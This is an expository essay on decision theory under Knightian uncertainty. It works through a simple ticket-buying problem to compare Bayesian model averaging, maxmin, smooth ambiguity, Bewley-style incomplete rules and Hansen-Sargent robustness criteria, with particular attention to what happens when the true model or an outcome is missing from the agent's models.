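# Knightian uncertainty and Bayesian model averaging when the true environment is missing from the agent's models

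## Risk, ambiguity, misspecification and unawareness

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which nobody has a reliable probability. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette. Decision theorists have two main ways of acting when the odds are in doubt. Both start with several models, each a probability distribution over what might happen. In Bayesian model averaging, the agent averages over the models and adjusts the weight of each as evidence comes in. A more cautious agent evaluates each act under the model least favourable to it and picks the act that does best. Economists call this the maxmin rule, and it is the usual formal answer to Knightian uncertainty.

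The standard justifications of both rules assume that one of the agent's models is correct. This is a strong assumption, because people who model the climate or an economy simplify on purpose. When the truth is missing from the agent's models, how far either rule can still be justified depends a good deal on what is missing.

### Knight's distinction

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) tries to explain why real firms make profits and losses, when perfect competition should lower prices to the level of costs and eliminate profit. Knight blamed imperfect foresight, but only where the uncertainty cannot be measured. Measurable uncertainty, he wrote, "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". For example, a champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant. The loss is therefore a cost like labour or materials, and the customer pays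 for it. Fire losses become similarly predictable once an insurer pools enough buildings.

Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. For a perfect die, one can calculate it. For house fires, one can't calculate it and has to count past cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar decisions to count, and has to estimate. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for situations like the manufacturer's. He admitted that the boundary is a matter of degree, since no insurer's class of buildings is perfectly uniform and hardly any decision is so unusual that nothing compares with it.

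Knight held that in a single case, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because they turn their opinion into a fraction and treat it like any other probability. Someone who has to bet on a draw from an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black balls, must act as though the chances were equal. This is much closer to Bayesian advice than to the maxmin rule, which may surprise readers who know only the modern use of Knight's name. He added that people also judge how far to trust their own estimates, and that their actions depend on this confidence as well as on the estimate.

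Knight also made a less noticed argument in the book, that people could plan perfectly without foreseeing particular events if they knew all the alternative possibilities and could ascertain the probability of each. Either condition can fail without the other. Most of what Knight wrote about uncertainty concerns the probabilities. But when he listed what makes foresight differ from person to person, he added, "for completeness", events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. In those cases the first condition fails, because the events are missing from the list of possibilities.

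### Four kinds of uncertainty and one ticket

A small decision problem, called the ticket problem, shows the differences. In each round, an agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.45 and a ticket that pays 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the ticket's outcome whichever option it chooses, so it gets the same information either way. Utility, the measure of how much the agent values an outcome, equals the payment here.

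The formal vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, sets it out briefly: there is a set of states, which exhaust the contingencies relevant to the decision, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. One round of the ticket problem has two states, success and failure. The ticket is the act that yields 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, while the sure payment yields 0.45 in both. The expected utility of an act f under a model p is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

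EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

If success has probability 0.6, the ticket has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the agent should take it.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci introduced the division of uncertainty that much of the recent literature uses. Their paper *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (2017) defines risk as uncertainty within a model, ambiguity as uncertainty across models, and misspecification as uncertainty about models, whose flaws are unknown. An agent that knows the ticket's chance of success is 0.6 faces only risk. If it knows only that the chance is either 0.2 or 0.6, with no given odds between the two, it faces ambiguity, the condition that Daniel Ellsberg's urn puzzle made famous in 1961. As Formenti states the definition, ambiguity comes with a "maintained assumption" that the truth is in the set of models.

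If the agent keeps its two models but the real chance of success is 0.5, drifts from round to round, or depends on the previous result, its model set is misspecified. Its list of possible outcomes is still complete, because each round ends in success or failure.

Unawareness is a fourth case. Suppose the chance of success is exactly 0.6, but one failure in eight also leaves the holder owing 10, a possibility the agent has never considered. The debt arises in 5 per cent of rounds, so the ticket is worth 0.6 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.10. An agent with a perfect model of success and failure will still buy it. Better estimates of the success rate don't help, and the agent learns of the debt only when it first has to pay, or sees that a holder would have had to pay.

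The mathematics used for "unknown flaws" does not cover missing outcomes, although the phrase is loose enough to include them. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision maker who fears that all its models are wrong and therefore considers every probability distribution on a fixed state space. In the ticket problem, this decision maker can consider any chance of success from 0 to 1, but the worst ticket it can conceive of is a worthless one, not one that leaves its holder with a debt of 10. The difference between a missing probability and a missing outcome matters more than any other in this subject, because a method that deals well with wrong probabilities may not help at all with an outcome that nobody listed.

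The distinction between ambiguity and misspecification is easier to challenge. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), a paper in mathematical finance, acknowledges that the distinction may look artificial, and uses "ambiguity" when the models come from a specific, often parametric, family. The agent could enlarge its family to include every constant chance between 0 and 1, which would add the missing 0.5. But the enlarged family would still leave out a chance that drifts. Its least favourable model would also give the ticket no chance of success, so a maxmin agent would prefer any sure payment above zero to the ticket. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn that allowing too many ways for a model to be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision. On the other hand, someone who knew precisely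 how the model was wrong would presumably correct it.

Formenti instead defends the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification by the agent's attitude. Under ambiguity, the agent is committed to the view that further information would concentrate its beliefs on some model in the set, while under misspecification it withholds that commitment. This reading is coherent and suits a theory of preferences, but it doesn't suit the question of harm, because an agent can be entirely confident in a set of models that are all false and will still lose money. "Misspecification" therefore means here that no model in the set is right, whether or not the agent suspects it.

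### How the two rules choose

Bayes' rule fixes how evidence changes the weights of the models. For two models A and B it reads

weight of A after the data = P(data | A) · w(A) / [P(data | A) · w(A) + P(data | B) · w(B)],

where w is the weight before the data (the prior) and P(data | A) is the probability of the data if A is right. Let A be the model with success chance 0.6 and B the model with 0.2, and start them at equal weights. After one success the weight of A is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

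Bayesian model averaging averages the predictions of all the models, using their current weights. Before any data, the average chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. The agent refuses the ticket because this is less than 0.45. After one success, the average rises to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50, so the agent buys. A failure in the first round would have lowered it to about 0.33. The agent buys whenever the weight of the 0.6 model exceeds 0.625.

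The maxmin rule needs no weights. Over a set C of models, the agent chooses the act f for which

min EU(f), taken over the models p in C,

is highest. The ticket's expected utility is 0.2 under one model and 0.6 under the other, so its score is 0.2. The sure payment scores 0.45 under both, and again the agent refuses. The theory usually works with a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions, which here means all the chances between 0.2 and 0.6. The minimum is 0.2 either way.

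Both agents refuse in the first round, but by different margins. If the sure payment were 0.35, the averaging agent would buy the ticket and the maxmin agent would not. They also respond differently to experience. The maxmin agent keeps refusing as long as the 0.2 model stays in the set, even after a thousand rounds in which 60% of the tickets paid. To learn, it needs a rule for dropping or discounting models, which the maxmin formula does not supply.

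### When no model in the set is right

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the model set. In the ticket problem, it holds if the chance is 0.2 or 0.6 and fails if the chance is 0.5. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace its place in decision theory to the statistician Abraham Wald, and they compare the correct model to the Arabian phoenix, which everyone says exists but nobody can locate. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on decision theory for econometricians, notes that the standard Bayesian rule imposes full confidence in the prior and in the models. Under Bayes' rule, the weights on the listed models always sum to one, so no weight is left for the possibility that all of them are false.

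To say how wrong a model is, statisticians mostly use relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a model q it is

R(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)], summed over all outcomes x.

Relative entropy is zero when the model matches the truth and grows as the model predicts worse. If the true chance is 0.5, relative entropy in natural logarithms is about 0.020 for the model that assigns 0.6 and about 0.223 for the model that assigns 0.2, so the 0.6 model is the best fit in the set. Berk's theorem, the basic result on Bayesian learning when no model in the set is true, describes where the weights end up in terms of relative entropy.

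A model's fit does not by itself determine whether decisions based on it are good. Grünwald (2016) writes in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses* that a wrong model can be adequate in one prediction context and grossly inadequate in another. Suppose an agent relies wholly on the 0.6 model when the true chance is 0.5. It correctly chooses the ticket over a sure payment of 0.45. If the sure payment rises to 0.55, it still chooses the ticket, but now earns 0.05 less per round on average than it would by taking the payment. The model's error is the same in both cases, but only the second payment lies between the model's estimate and the true chance.

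Regret measures such losses as the payoff an agent loses relative to a stated benchmark policy. If the true chance is 0.5 and the agent takes the sure 0.45 every time, its expected regret against always buying is 0.05 a round, or 50 over a thousand rounds. Against always taking the sure payment, its regret is zero. A guarantee of low regret therefore means little if the benchmark is poor. Regret still has a large advantage because it compares payoffs, which exist whether or not the truth is among the agent's models.

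Relative entropy also shows how a missing outcome differs from one to which every model gives probability zero. Suppose the debt of 10 is on the agent's list, but all its models rule it out. The formula then divides by zero, and the relative entropy is infinite. Bayes' rule also fails when the debt arrives, because every model gave the data probability zero and the fraction becomes 0/0. This is misspecification, and the agent can guard against it by giving every listed outcome some small probability. If the debt is not on the list, the sum has no term for it. The 0.6 model then fits perfectly over success and failure alone, with relative entropy zero, but the ticket is still a terrible buy. A maxmin agent that also keeps the 0.2 model refuses the ticket and avoids the debt, but only by luck. If the debt had been attached to the sure payment instead, the same caution would have led the agent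 to take the payment and incur the debt.

### What it can mean for a rule to remain meaningful

The claim that a decision rule "still makes sense" without a true model can mean any of four things. The least demanding is that the rule still yields a choice. Both rules nearly always do. Given a list of states, a payoff for each and at least one model, the calculation works even if every number in it is wrong, and fails only in a case like the 0/0 above.

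A stronger claim is that axioms justify the choice. Savage proved that a person whose preferences among acts satisfy certain consistency conditions must choose as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later proved a counterpart for the maxmin rule. Savage's conditions do not require the probabilities to be accurate, so misspecification alone violates none of them. A missing state is harder to accommodate, because the conditions concern acts defined on a given list of states. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* quotes with sympathy Savage's view that the axioms "should be forgotten" once they have been used in the proofs. That may be good advice for applied work, but it also makes it easy to forget that the axioms take the list of states as given.

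We can also ask whether a rule's stated guarantee holds. The maxmin rule guarantees that if the true model is in the set, the expected payoff of the chosen act is at least its score. If the sure payment is only 0.15, the maxmin agent now buys the ticket, which has a guaranteed expected payoff of 0.2. But if the true chance is 0.1, which is outside the set, the agent's expected payoff is only 0.1, and the guarantee fails.

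Finally, long-run payoff, which is probably what most people care about, can be acceptable even when the justification no longer holds. If the true chance is 0.5, an averaging agent that puts nearly all its weight on the 0.6 model forecasts the wrong probability in every round, yet it buys the ticket and earns 0.50, the most that any fixed choice offers. By contrast, the buyer who has never thought of the debt may satisfy all of Savage's axioms in its preferences among the acts it can describe, but it earns 0.10 a round when it could have earned 0.45.

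## What the axioms for Knightian uncertainty assume

Economists usually defend a decision rule with a representation theorem. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences among acts meet a few conditions, called axioms, chooses as if following the rule, whether or not they ever do its arithmetic. The probabilities are derived from the preferences. Someone who finds the ticket exactly as good as a sure 0.45 acts as if its chance of success were 0.45. The approach is attractive because the axioms can seem obviously right when the rule does not.

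### Savage's theorem and small worlds

In *Foundations of Statistics* (first edition 1954), Savage (1972) began by requiring that a person's preferences rank all acts, without gaps or cycles. He wanted such axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He wrote that when he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and he had no trouble reversing one of the three preferences.

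His best-known axiom comes from what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats were. He should therefore buy it without knowing. The formal version, P2, concerns two acts that have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur. The preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. From P2 and the other axioms, Savage derived a utility u and a single probability distribution p such that

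f is at least as good as g if and only if EU(f) ≥ EU(g) under p.

Savage's own example shows how he thought of states. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. There are two states, good and rotten. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage answered, there are four states, one for each combination of a good or rotten egg and a yes or no answer to that question. He thought it obvious that this solution works in general. It works for any doubt that the cook can put into words. The ticket buyer who faces an unsuspected debt could likewise split failure into failure with and without the debt, but only after thinking of the debt.

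Savage wrote that the principle "Look before you leap", taken to its extreme, would require a person to choose one policy for their whole life, in every detail, considering every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, and added that people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice, they confine their attention to a "small world", a problem simple enough for the principle to apply. He could offer no criteria for selecting small worlds. He thought the selection might be a matter of judgment and experience, but that people agree on it fairly well in practice.

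The economist Ken Binmore relies heavily on this passage. In *Rational Decisions* he argues that Savage's restriction makes Bayesian decision theory inappropriate for the "large worlds" of scientific discovery and macroeconomics. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses Savage's two proverbs to define a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap, and a large world as one where there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. This reads slightly more into Savage than he wrote. Savage ridiculed planning a whole life at once, and he went on to recommend the theory for problems that a person has deliberately narrowed. Binmore is still right on the practical point, because if Savage had no criteria for narrowing a problem, his theorem doesn't guarantee that a given small world leaves out nothing important.

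### Ellsberg's urn and the maxmin axioms

Most later work accepted Savage's list of states and challenged P2 instead. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 1 if the ball is one of the colours it covers.

| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
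| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. In both cases they pick the bet whose odds they know. No single distribution fits these choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires it to be less probable. The choices also violate P2. The two pairs of bets differ only in their payoff on yellow, which is 0 for both bets in the first pair and 1 for both in the second, so the preference should not flip. The last column shows that the maxmin rule produces this pattern if the agent's set includes every possible mix of black and yellow.

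Formenti considers these preferences defensible when the stakes are high enough. He also points out that a person facing the urn is ignorant of only one number, which is rare in serious decisions. Anyone who believes the description of the urn knows that the truth is in the set. Realizability therefore holds by construction in the example that did most to discredit the single prior.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for the maxmin rule in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). In their setup, acts lead to lotteries with known odds, so an agent can mix two acts, for example by letting a fair coin decide which to hold. They kept a complete and transitive ranking of acts, as well as monotonicity, which requires that if f is at least as good as g in every state, it is at least as good overall. A continuity condition rules out sudden jumps in preference.

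Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom. Under the classical axiom, a person who prefers act f to act g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third act to the same mixture of g with that act. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third act has the same consequence in every state. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between f and g finds a mixture of the two at least as good as either.

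The ticket problem shows why the exception matters. Add a mirror ticket, which pays 1 on failure and 0 on success, and let the agent's set contain every chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. Each ticket scores 0.4, so the agent is indifferent between them and prefers a sure 0.45 to either. But half a share in each ticket pays 0.5 whatever happens, because the two halves hedge each other, so the agent prefers this combination to the sure payment. Classical independence rules that out. It requires an agent who is indifferent between the two tickets to be indifferent between the mirror ticket and an equal mix of both.

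Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility u and a closed convex set C of distributions such that

f is at least as good as g if and only if min EU(f) ≥ min EU(g), with each minimum taken over the p in C.

As long as the person is not indifferent among all acts, C is unique, so an observer who knows all of the person's preferences can infer it. The theorem does not determine which models an agent should consider. A person who buys the ticket at 0.45 and one who refuses it can both satisfy every axiom, with different sets. No axiom refers to a true distribution, so none requires C to contain it.

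### Softer rules and incomplete ones

The maxmin rule gives every model in the set the same standing, however far-fetched, and gives no standing at all to models outside it. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a gentler rule in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model. As Formenti sets it out, the agent has weights μ over models and scores an act by

Σ μ(p) · φ(EU(f) under p), summed over the models p (or the corresponding integral).

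The function φ is increasing. If it is a straight line, the rule is ordinary Bayesian averaging. If it is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from model to model. With equal weights on the success chances 0.2 and 0.6, and the square root as φ, the ticket's score is (√0.2 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.61. A sure payment of 0.37 has the same score, so the ticket is worth 0.37 to this agent, compared with 0.40 for the averaging agent and 0.20 for the maxmin agent. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the agent's choices come to maxmin over the models with positive weight.

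Other theorists dropped the requirement that a person rank every pair of acts. Savage had considered this and guessed that it "would prove a blind alley". The economist Truman Bewley went down it anyway. In his unanimity rule,

f is at least as good as g if and only if EU(f) ≥ EU(g) under every p in C.

With chances from 0.2 to 0.6, this agent prefers the ticket to a sure 0.15 and prefers a sure 0.65 to the ticket, but it does not rank the ticket against a sure 0.45. Bewley added an assumption of inertia for such cases, meaning that people keep what they have unless an alternative is better under every model. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects his unanimity rule to maxmin by using the same set of distributions for both. The unanimity rule describes "objectively rational" preferences, while maxmin describes what is "subjectively rational" when a person has to choose anyway.

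An incomplete ranking needs a further rule to say which acts are permissible. Maximality permits f unless some available g beats it under every model:

there is no available g such that EU(g) > EU(f) for all p in C.

The philosopher Isaac Levi's E-admissibility is stricter. It permits f only if f is the best available act under at least one model:

there is some p in C such that EU(f) ≥ EU(g) for every available g.

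The two tests agree when there are only two acts, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the agent must choose among the ticket, the mirror ticket and the sure 0.45, the chance of success is between 0.2 and 0.6, and half shares are not available. Whatever the chance, one of the tickets is worth at least 0.5, so the sure payment is never the best act and fails Levi's test. It passes maximality because neither ticket beats it throughout the range. The ticket is worth only 0.2 when the chance is 0.2, and the mirror ticket is worth only 0.4 when the chance is 0.6. The maxmin rule selects the sure payment, which Levi's test rules out, because its score of 0.45 is the highest of the three.

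### When the truth lies outside the set

These disagreements disappear if the agent's models give the ticket a success chance of 0.5 or 0.6 and the only alternative is the sure 0.45.

| Rule | Models 0.2 and 0.6 | Models 0.5 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | worth 0.40, refuse | worth 0.55, buy |
| Smooth, square root | worth 0.37, refuse | worth 0.55, buy |
| Maxmin | worth 0.20, refuse | worth 0.50, buy |
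| Unanimity | no ranking | buy |
| Maximality | either permitted | buy |
| E-admissibility | either permitted | buy |

With the second pair of models, every rule selects the ticket. Under both models, the maxmin agent's expected payoff is at least 0.5. If the true chance is 0.1, it earns 0.1 a round on average, which is 0.35 less than the sure payment, or 350 less over a thousand rounds. The averaging agent loses the same amount, whatever weights it puts on the two models. The maxmin rule protects the agent only against the worst case among its models, and here both models overstate the chance.

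The guarantee holds somewhat more widely than this example suggests. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so an act's value under a mixture of two models lies between its values under each. The guarantee therefore covers the convex hull of the set, which is the set together with all mixtures of its members. If an agent has the models 0.2 and 0.6 and the true chance is 0.5, neither model is correct. But 0.5 is a mixture of the two, with weight 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on the second, and the ticket's real value is above its score of 0.2. The guarantee also holds if the chance drifts from round to round but stays between 0.2 and 0.6. This is an advantage of working with sets, because the guarantee still holds despite many small errors in the individual models.

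The protection fails for some acts when the true distribution lies outside the hull. A standard result about convex sets, which Gilboa and Schmeidler use to prove that C is unique, implies that for any distribution outside a closed convex set, some act's score exceeds its real value. If the true chance is 0.9 and the set runs from 0.2 to 0.6, the ticket is worth more than its score, but the mirror ticket scores 0.4 and is worth only 0.1. Whether a false set does harm therefore depends on the available acts as well as the size of the error.

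Widening the set until it must contain the truth ensures that the guarantee holds. But an agent that admits every chance of success from 0 to 1 never buys the ticket, so it forgoes 0.55 a round if every ticket succeeds. In larger problems too, once the set contains every distribution over the states, an act's score is its worst outcome in any state, and nothing the agent knows about probabilities affects its choice.

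In the ticket problem, the agent buys if the lowest chance in the set is above 0.45 and refuses if it is below. The axioms don't help decide whether a model with a chance of 0.44 belongs in the set, because the theorem shows only that a person's existing preferences imply some set. Later axioms replace the sharp boundary with a penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the agent's models, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty.

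No choice of set helps when an outcome is missing from the list, because all the rules above work from expected utilities, which depend only on an act's consequences in the listed states. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.6, and a second ticket pays 0.01 more than the first on both success and failure. Only the second ticket carries the unlisted debt of 10, which falls due in 5 per cent of rounds, so it is worth 0.61 − 0.50 = 0.11, against 0.60 for the first. Yet it looks better by 0.01 under every distribution over success and failure, so an agent choosing between the two will pick it under any of the six rules, even with the widest possible set. Monotonicity, perhaps the least controversial axiom, is enough to produce this mistake.

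### Is aversion to ambiguity irrational?

Some critics reject the maxmin rule even for an agent with a complete list of states and the truth in its set. In a 2014 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Nate Soares, writing as So8res, recounts a debate with a defender of the rule whom he calls Sir Percy. Sir Percy puts the chance that a coin landed heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and returns $1.10 on heads, and a second does the same on tails. If heads and tails are equally likely, each bet gains 5 cents on average. Sir Percy refuses each bet on its own, because it would lose 6 cents on average if its chance of winning were 0.4, but he accepts the two together for a certain gain of 10 cents.

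This is the hedging that the uncertainty-aversion axiom allows, and no single probability of heads would make a Bayesian choose the same way. Soares objects that the Bayesian will end up richer. Sir Percy replies that he does better in the worst case and loses nothing if both bets stay open. Soares is unpersuaded because opportunities often pass before the matching one arrives. He also suspects that much apparent ambiguity aversion has other causes. For example, if the person offering Ellsberg's bets can choose the number of black balls and wants to win, a Bayesian will make Ellsberg's choices too. Soares grants that a rational agent might dislike ambiguity in principle, but he concludes that in humans it is a bias.

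Sir Percy could answer part of this by applying maxmin to a whole plan instead of to each bet separately, at least when he expects the second offer. But plans raise a harder problem, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) develop in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. This was a draft of their 2009 article, *The ambiguity aversion literature*. Their urn has the same proportions as the one above, so we can keep the colours used there and raise the prize to 10. Before the draw, a maxmin agent values a bet on black or yellow at 6.67 and a bet on red or yellow at 3.33. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, may then choose between red and black. The agent plans to choose black.

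Now it learns that the ball is not yellow, and it updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red scores 3.33 and black scores 0, so the agent abandons its plan and picks red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider three ways of handling the reversal and find all of them embarrassing:

- A naive agent doesn't foresee it. It may pay a small fee to keep the choice open and end up holding red or yellow minus the fee, when it could have had red or yellow for nothing.
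- A sophisticated agent foresees the reversal and prefers not to learn whether the ball is yellow. On these numbers, it would pay up to 3.33 to remain ignorant.
- A committed agent sticks to its plan, but then sunk costs affect its choices. Suppose that winning on yellow costs 3 in advance. The agent pays, because black or yellow minus 3 is worth 3.67 and a plain bet on red only 3.33, and it later picks black. At a cost of 3.50 it would not have paid, and would later have picked red. Once yellow is out of the question, the remaining choice is the same in both cases except for money already spent.

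Hanany and Klibanoff proposed to restore consistency by discarding the distributions that would make the agent abandon its plan. In the sunk-cost example, the agent that paid would discard those in which black has a chance below 1/6. After learning that the ball is not yellow, it would give black a chance of at least 1/3, while the agent that didn't pay would still allow a chance of zero on the same evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that something that changes for reasons other than information is no longer a belief.

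Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler: a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing an analysis of it, without any new facts. Someone who studies an analysis of their choice about the urn and stands by it would therefore count as rational. Siniscalchi takes roughly that position in *Two out of three ain't bad*, a comment on the published article, arguing that the seemingly unreasonable behaviour, including the refusal of free information, reflects basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also limit their criticism, saying that they do not address Bewley's incomplete preferences or rules based on regret.

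The examples do show that maxmin causes problems in decisions that unfold over time, and that Bayesian averaging avoids them. But this advantage is one of consistency, which an agent can have even when all its models are false. A Bayesian whose only models are 0.5 and 0.6 sticks to its plans, ignores sunk costs and never pays to avoid information, yet it still loses 0.35 a round when the true chance is 0.1. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) themselves credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics, because the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one.

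## Axioms for an agent that doubts all its models

An agent whose models give the ticket a 0.5 or 0.6 chance of success buys it under all six rules of the last section, and loses badly if the true chance is 0.1. Hansen and the economist Thomas Sargent proposed a rule that lets an agent use a model without fully trusting it. Later work gave axioms for the rule and extended it to several models.

### A price on leaving the model

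In Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion, the agent starts from one reference model q. It then imagines an opponent, conventionally called nature, that can replace q with any other distribution p in order to make an act look bad. Nature has to pay for this, at a price of λ times the relative entropy of p from q. The value of an act f is

V(f) = min { EU(f) under p + λ · R(p‖q) }, taken over all distributions p.

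If λ is infinite, nature can't depart from q, so the agent maximises expected utility under q. The lower λ is, the more the agent fears that its model is wrong. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* traces the idea to robust control, a field of engineering whose researchers had grown dissatisfied with the assumption that shocks to a system are independent and normally distributed.

The minimum has a simple formula, which requires only the reference model:

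V(f) = −λ ln E[exp(−u/λ)], with the expectation taken under q.

Suppose the ticket costs 0.45 and the reference model gives it a success chance of 0.5. With λ = 5, nature lowers the chance to 0.45 at a penalty of about 0.025, so the ticket is worth 0.475 and the agent buys it. With λ = 2, nature lowers the chance to about 0.38 at a penalty of about 0.06, so the ticket is worth 0.438 and the agent refuses it. The agent buys only when λ is above about 2.48.

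The criterion also gives a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. Because V(f) is a minimum over all distributions, the act's true expected utility is at least V(f) minus λ times the relative entropy of the truth from q. With λ = 5 and a true chance of 0.45, this guarantees the ticket buyer 0.45, which is what the ticket is worth. With a true chance of 0.1, the guarantee is −1.37, which is useless because the ticket cannot lose money. Unlike the maxmin guarantee, which can fail as soon as the truth leaves the set, this one weakens gradually as the model's error grows, but it is informative only when the error is small.

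Doubting its models does not always change what the agent does. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* gives an example of a forecasting problem with squared-error loss and normally distributed shocks, in which the robust forecast is the same as the ordinary one and the agent only expects to do worse. But if λ is no larger than the variance of the shock, the worst case is infinitely bad for every forecast, so the criterion cannot rank the forecasts.

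A risk-averse agent with exponential utility would use the same formula even if it trusted q completely. The axioms distinguish that agent from one that doubts q by including lotteries with known odds. With λ = 2, the agent that doubts q would pay up to 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 if a coin it knows to be fair lands heads, but only 0.438 for a ticket that pays 1 with a chance of 0.5 according to a model.

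### Structured and unstructured models

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extended the criterion to a set Q of structured models, which the agent has substantive reasons to consider, such as the climate models available to a policy maker. All other distributions are unstructured. The agent has no scientific argument for them and uses them only to explore how its structured models might fail. The extended criterion has two minimisations:

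V(f) = min over all p of { EU(f) under p + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

Here c is a statistical distance, which is zero only when p = q. The inner minimum is the distance from p to the nearest structured model. If c is λ times relative entropy, the agent can compute the multiplier value for each structured model and take the lowest.

For the models 0.2 and 0.6 with λ = 5, the two values of the ticket are 0.185 and 0.576. The ticket is worth the lower one, 0.185, which is slightly less than its maxmin score of 0.2. For the models 0.5 and 0.6 with λ = 2, the ticket is worth 0.438, and this agent refuses it, though an agent using any of the other six rules would have bought it. Refusing saves the agent 0.35 a round if the true chance is 0.1 and gives up 0.05 a round if it is 0.5.

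The axioms concern two preferences, an approach that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues took from *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. The first is a dominance relation, which contains the rankings the agent could defend to others. It applies the unanimity rule to multiplier values (or their counterparts for another distance) instead of expected utilities. The second preference governs the agent's behaviour and ranks every pair of acts.

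Two axioms connect the dominance relation to the agent's behaviour. Consistency requires the agent to follow the dominance relation wherever it ranks two acts. Caution requires the agent to take a sure payment unless the uncertain act dominates it. If the ticket's expected value is 0.2 under one model and 0.6 under the other, neither the ticket nor a sure payment of 0.45 dominates the other, so a cautious agent refuses the ticket.

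Two more axioms give the structured models their special status. Under objective Q-coherence, the agent is indifferent between two acts if every structured model gives probability one to their having the same consequence. Under subjective Q-coherence, a distribution p is in Q, or is a mixture of models in Q, exactly when the agent never values an act above its expected utility under p. With a single reference model of 0.5 and λ = 5, the ticket is worth 0.475. This is below 0.5, as the axiom requires, but above 0.45, so a model that puts the chance at 0.45 is unstructured.

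The remaining axioms keep the agent's judgements consistent as Q changes. For instance, if f dominates g under a set of models, it still does after the agent drops some of them. The axioms and some technical conditions hold exactly when some utility u and distance c represent both preferences as above. Once u is fixed, c is unique.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, an observer infers the set of distributions from a person's choices. Here the agent starts with a set of models, Q, and the axioms constrain how it uses them. This setup suits someone who already has a set of scientific models and wants advice. But like the maxmin axioms, these axioms do not require the models to be even roughly accurate.

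### Why independence has to go

The dominance relation satisfies only a weak form of independence. If the agent mixes two acts with the same sure payment, the ranking of the mixtures must not depend on the size of that payment. It may depend on the payment's share of the mixture, and therefore on the stakes.

If every payoff in the ticket problem is multiplied by ten, the ticket pays 10 and the alternative is a sure 4.5. With a reference model of 0.5 and λ = 5, the ticket is worth 2.83, so the agent refuses it, although it chose the original ticket over a sure 0.45. Its choice changes because the expected payoffs grow tenfold while the penalty for changing the model stays the same. An agent that maximises expected utility or uses the maxmin rule would make the same choice in both problems.

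Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of independence rules out this reversal, because the small problem is a mixture of one tenth of the large one and nine tenths of a sure zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the agent satisfies this version, or the stronger full independence, its behaviour reduces to the maxmin rule over its structured models.

Suppose nature can switch to some unstructured model at a finite penalty. As the stakes grow, that penalty becomes negligible, and the agent ends up valuing each act at no more than its expected utility under that model. If the agent must choose the same way at every scale, this limit must also hold at small stakes. But subjective Q-coherence allows such a limit only for structured models and their mixtures. The penalty for every other model must therefore be infinite, so the agent acts as though its structured models could not be wrong.

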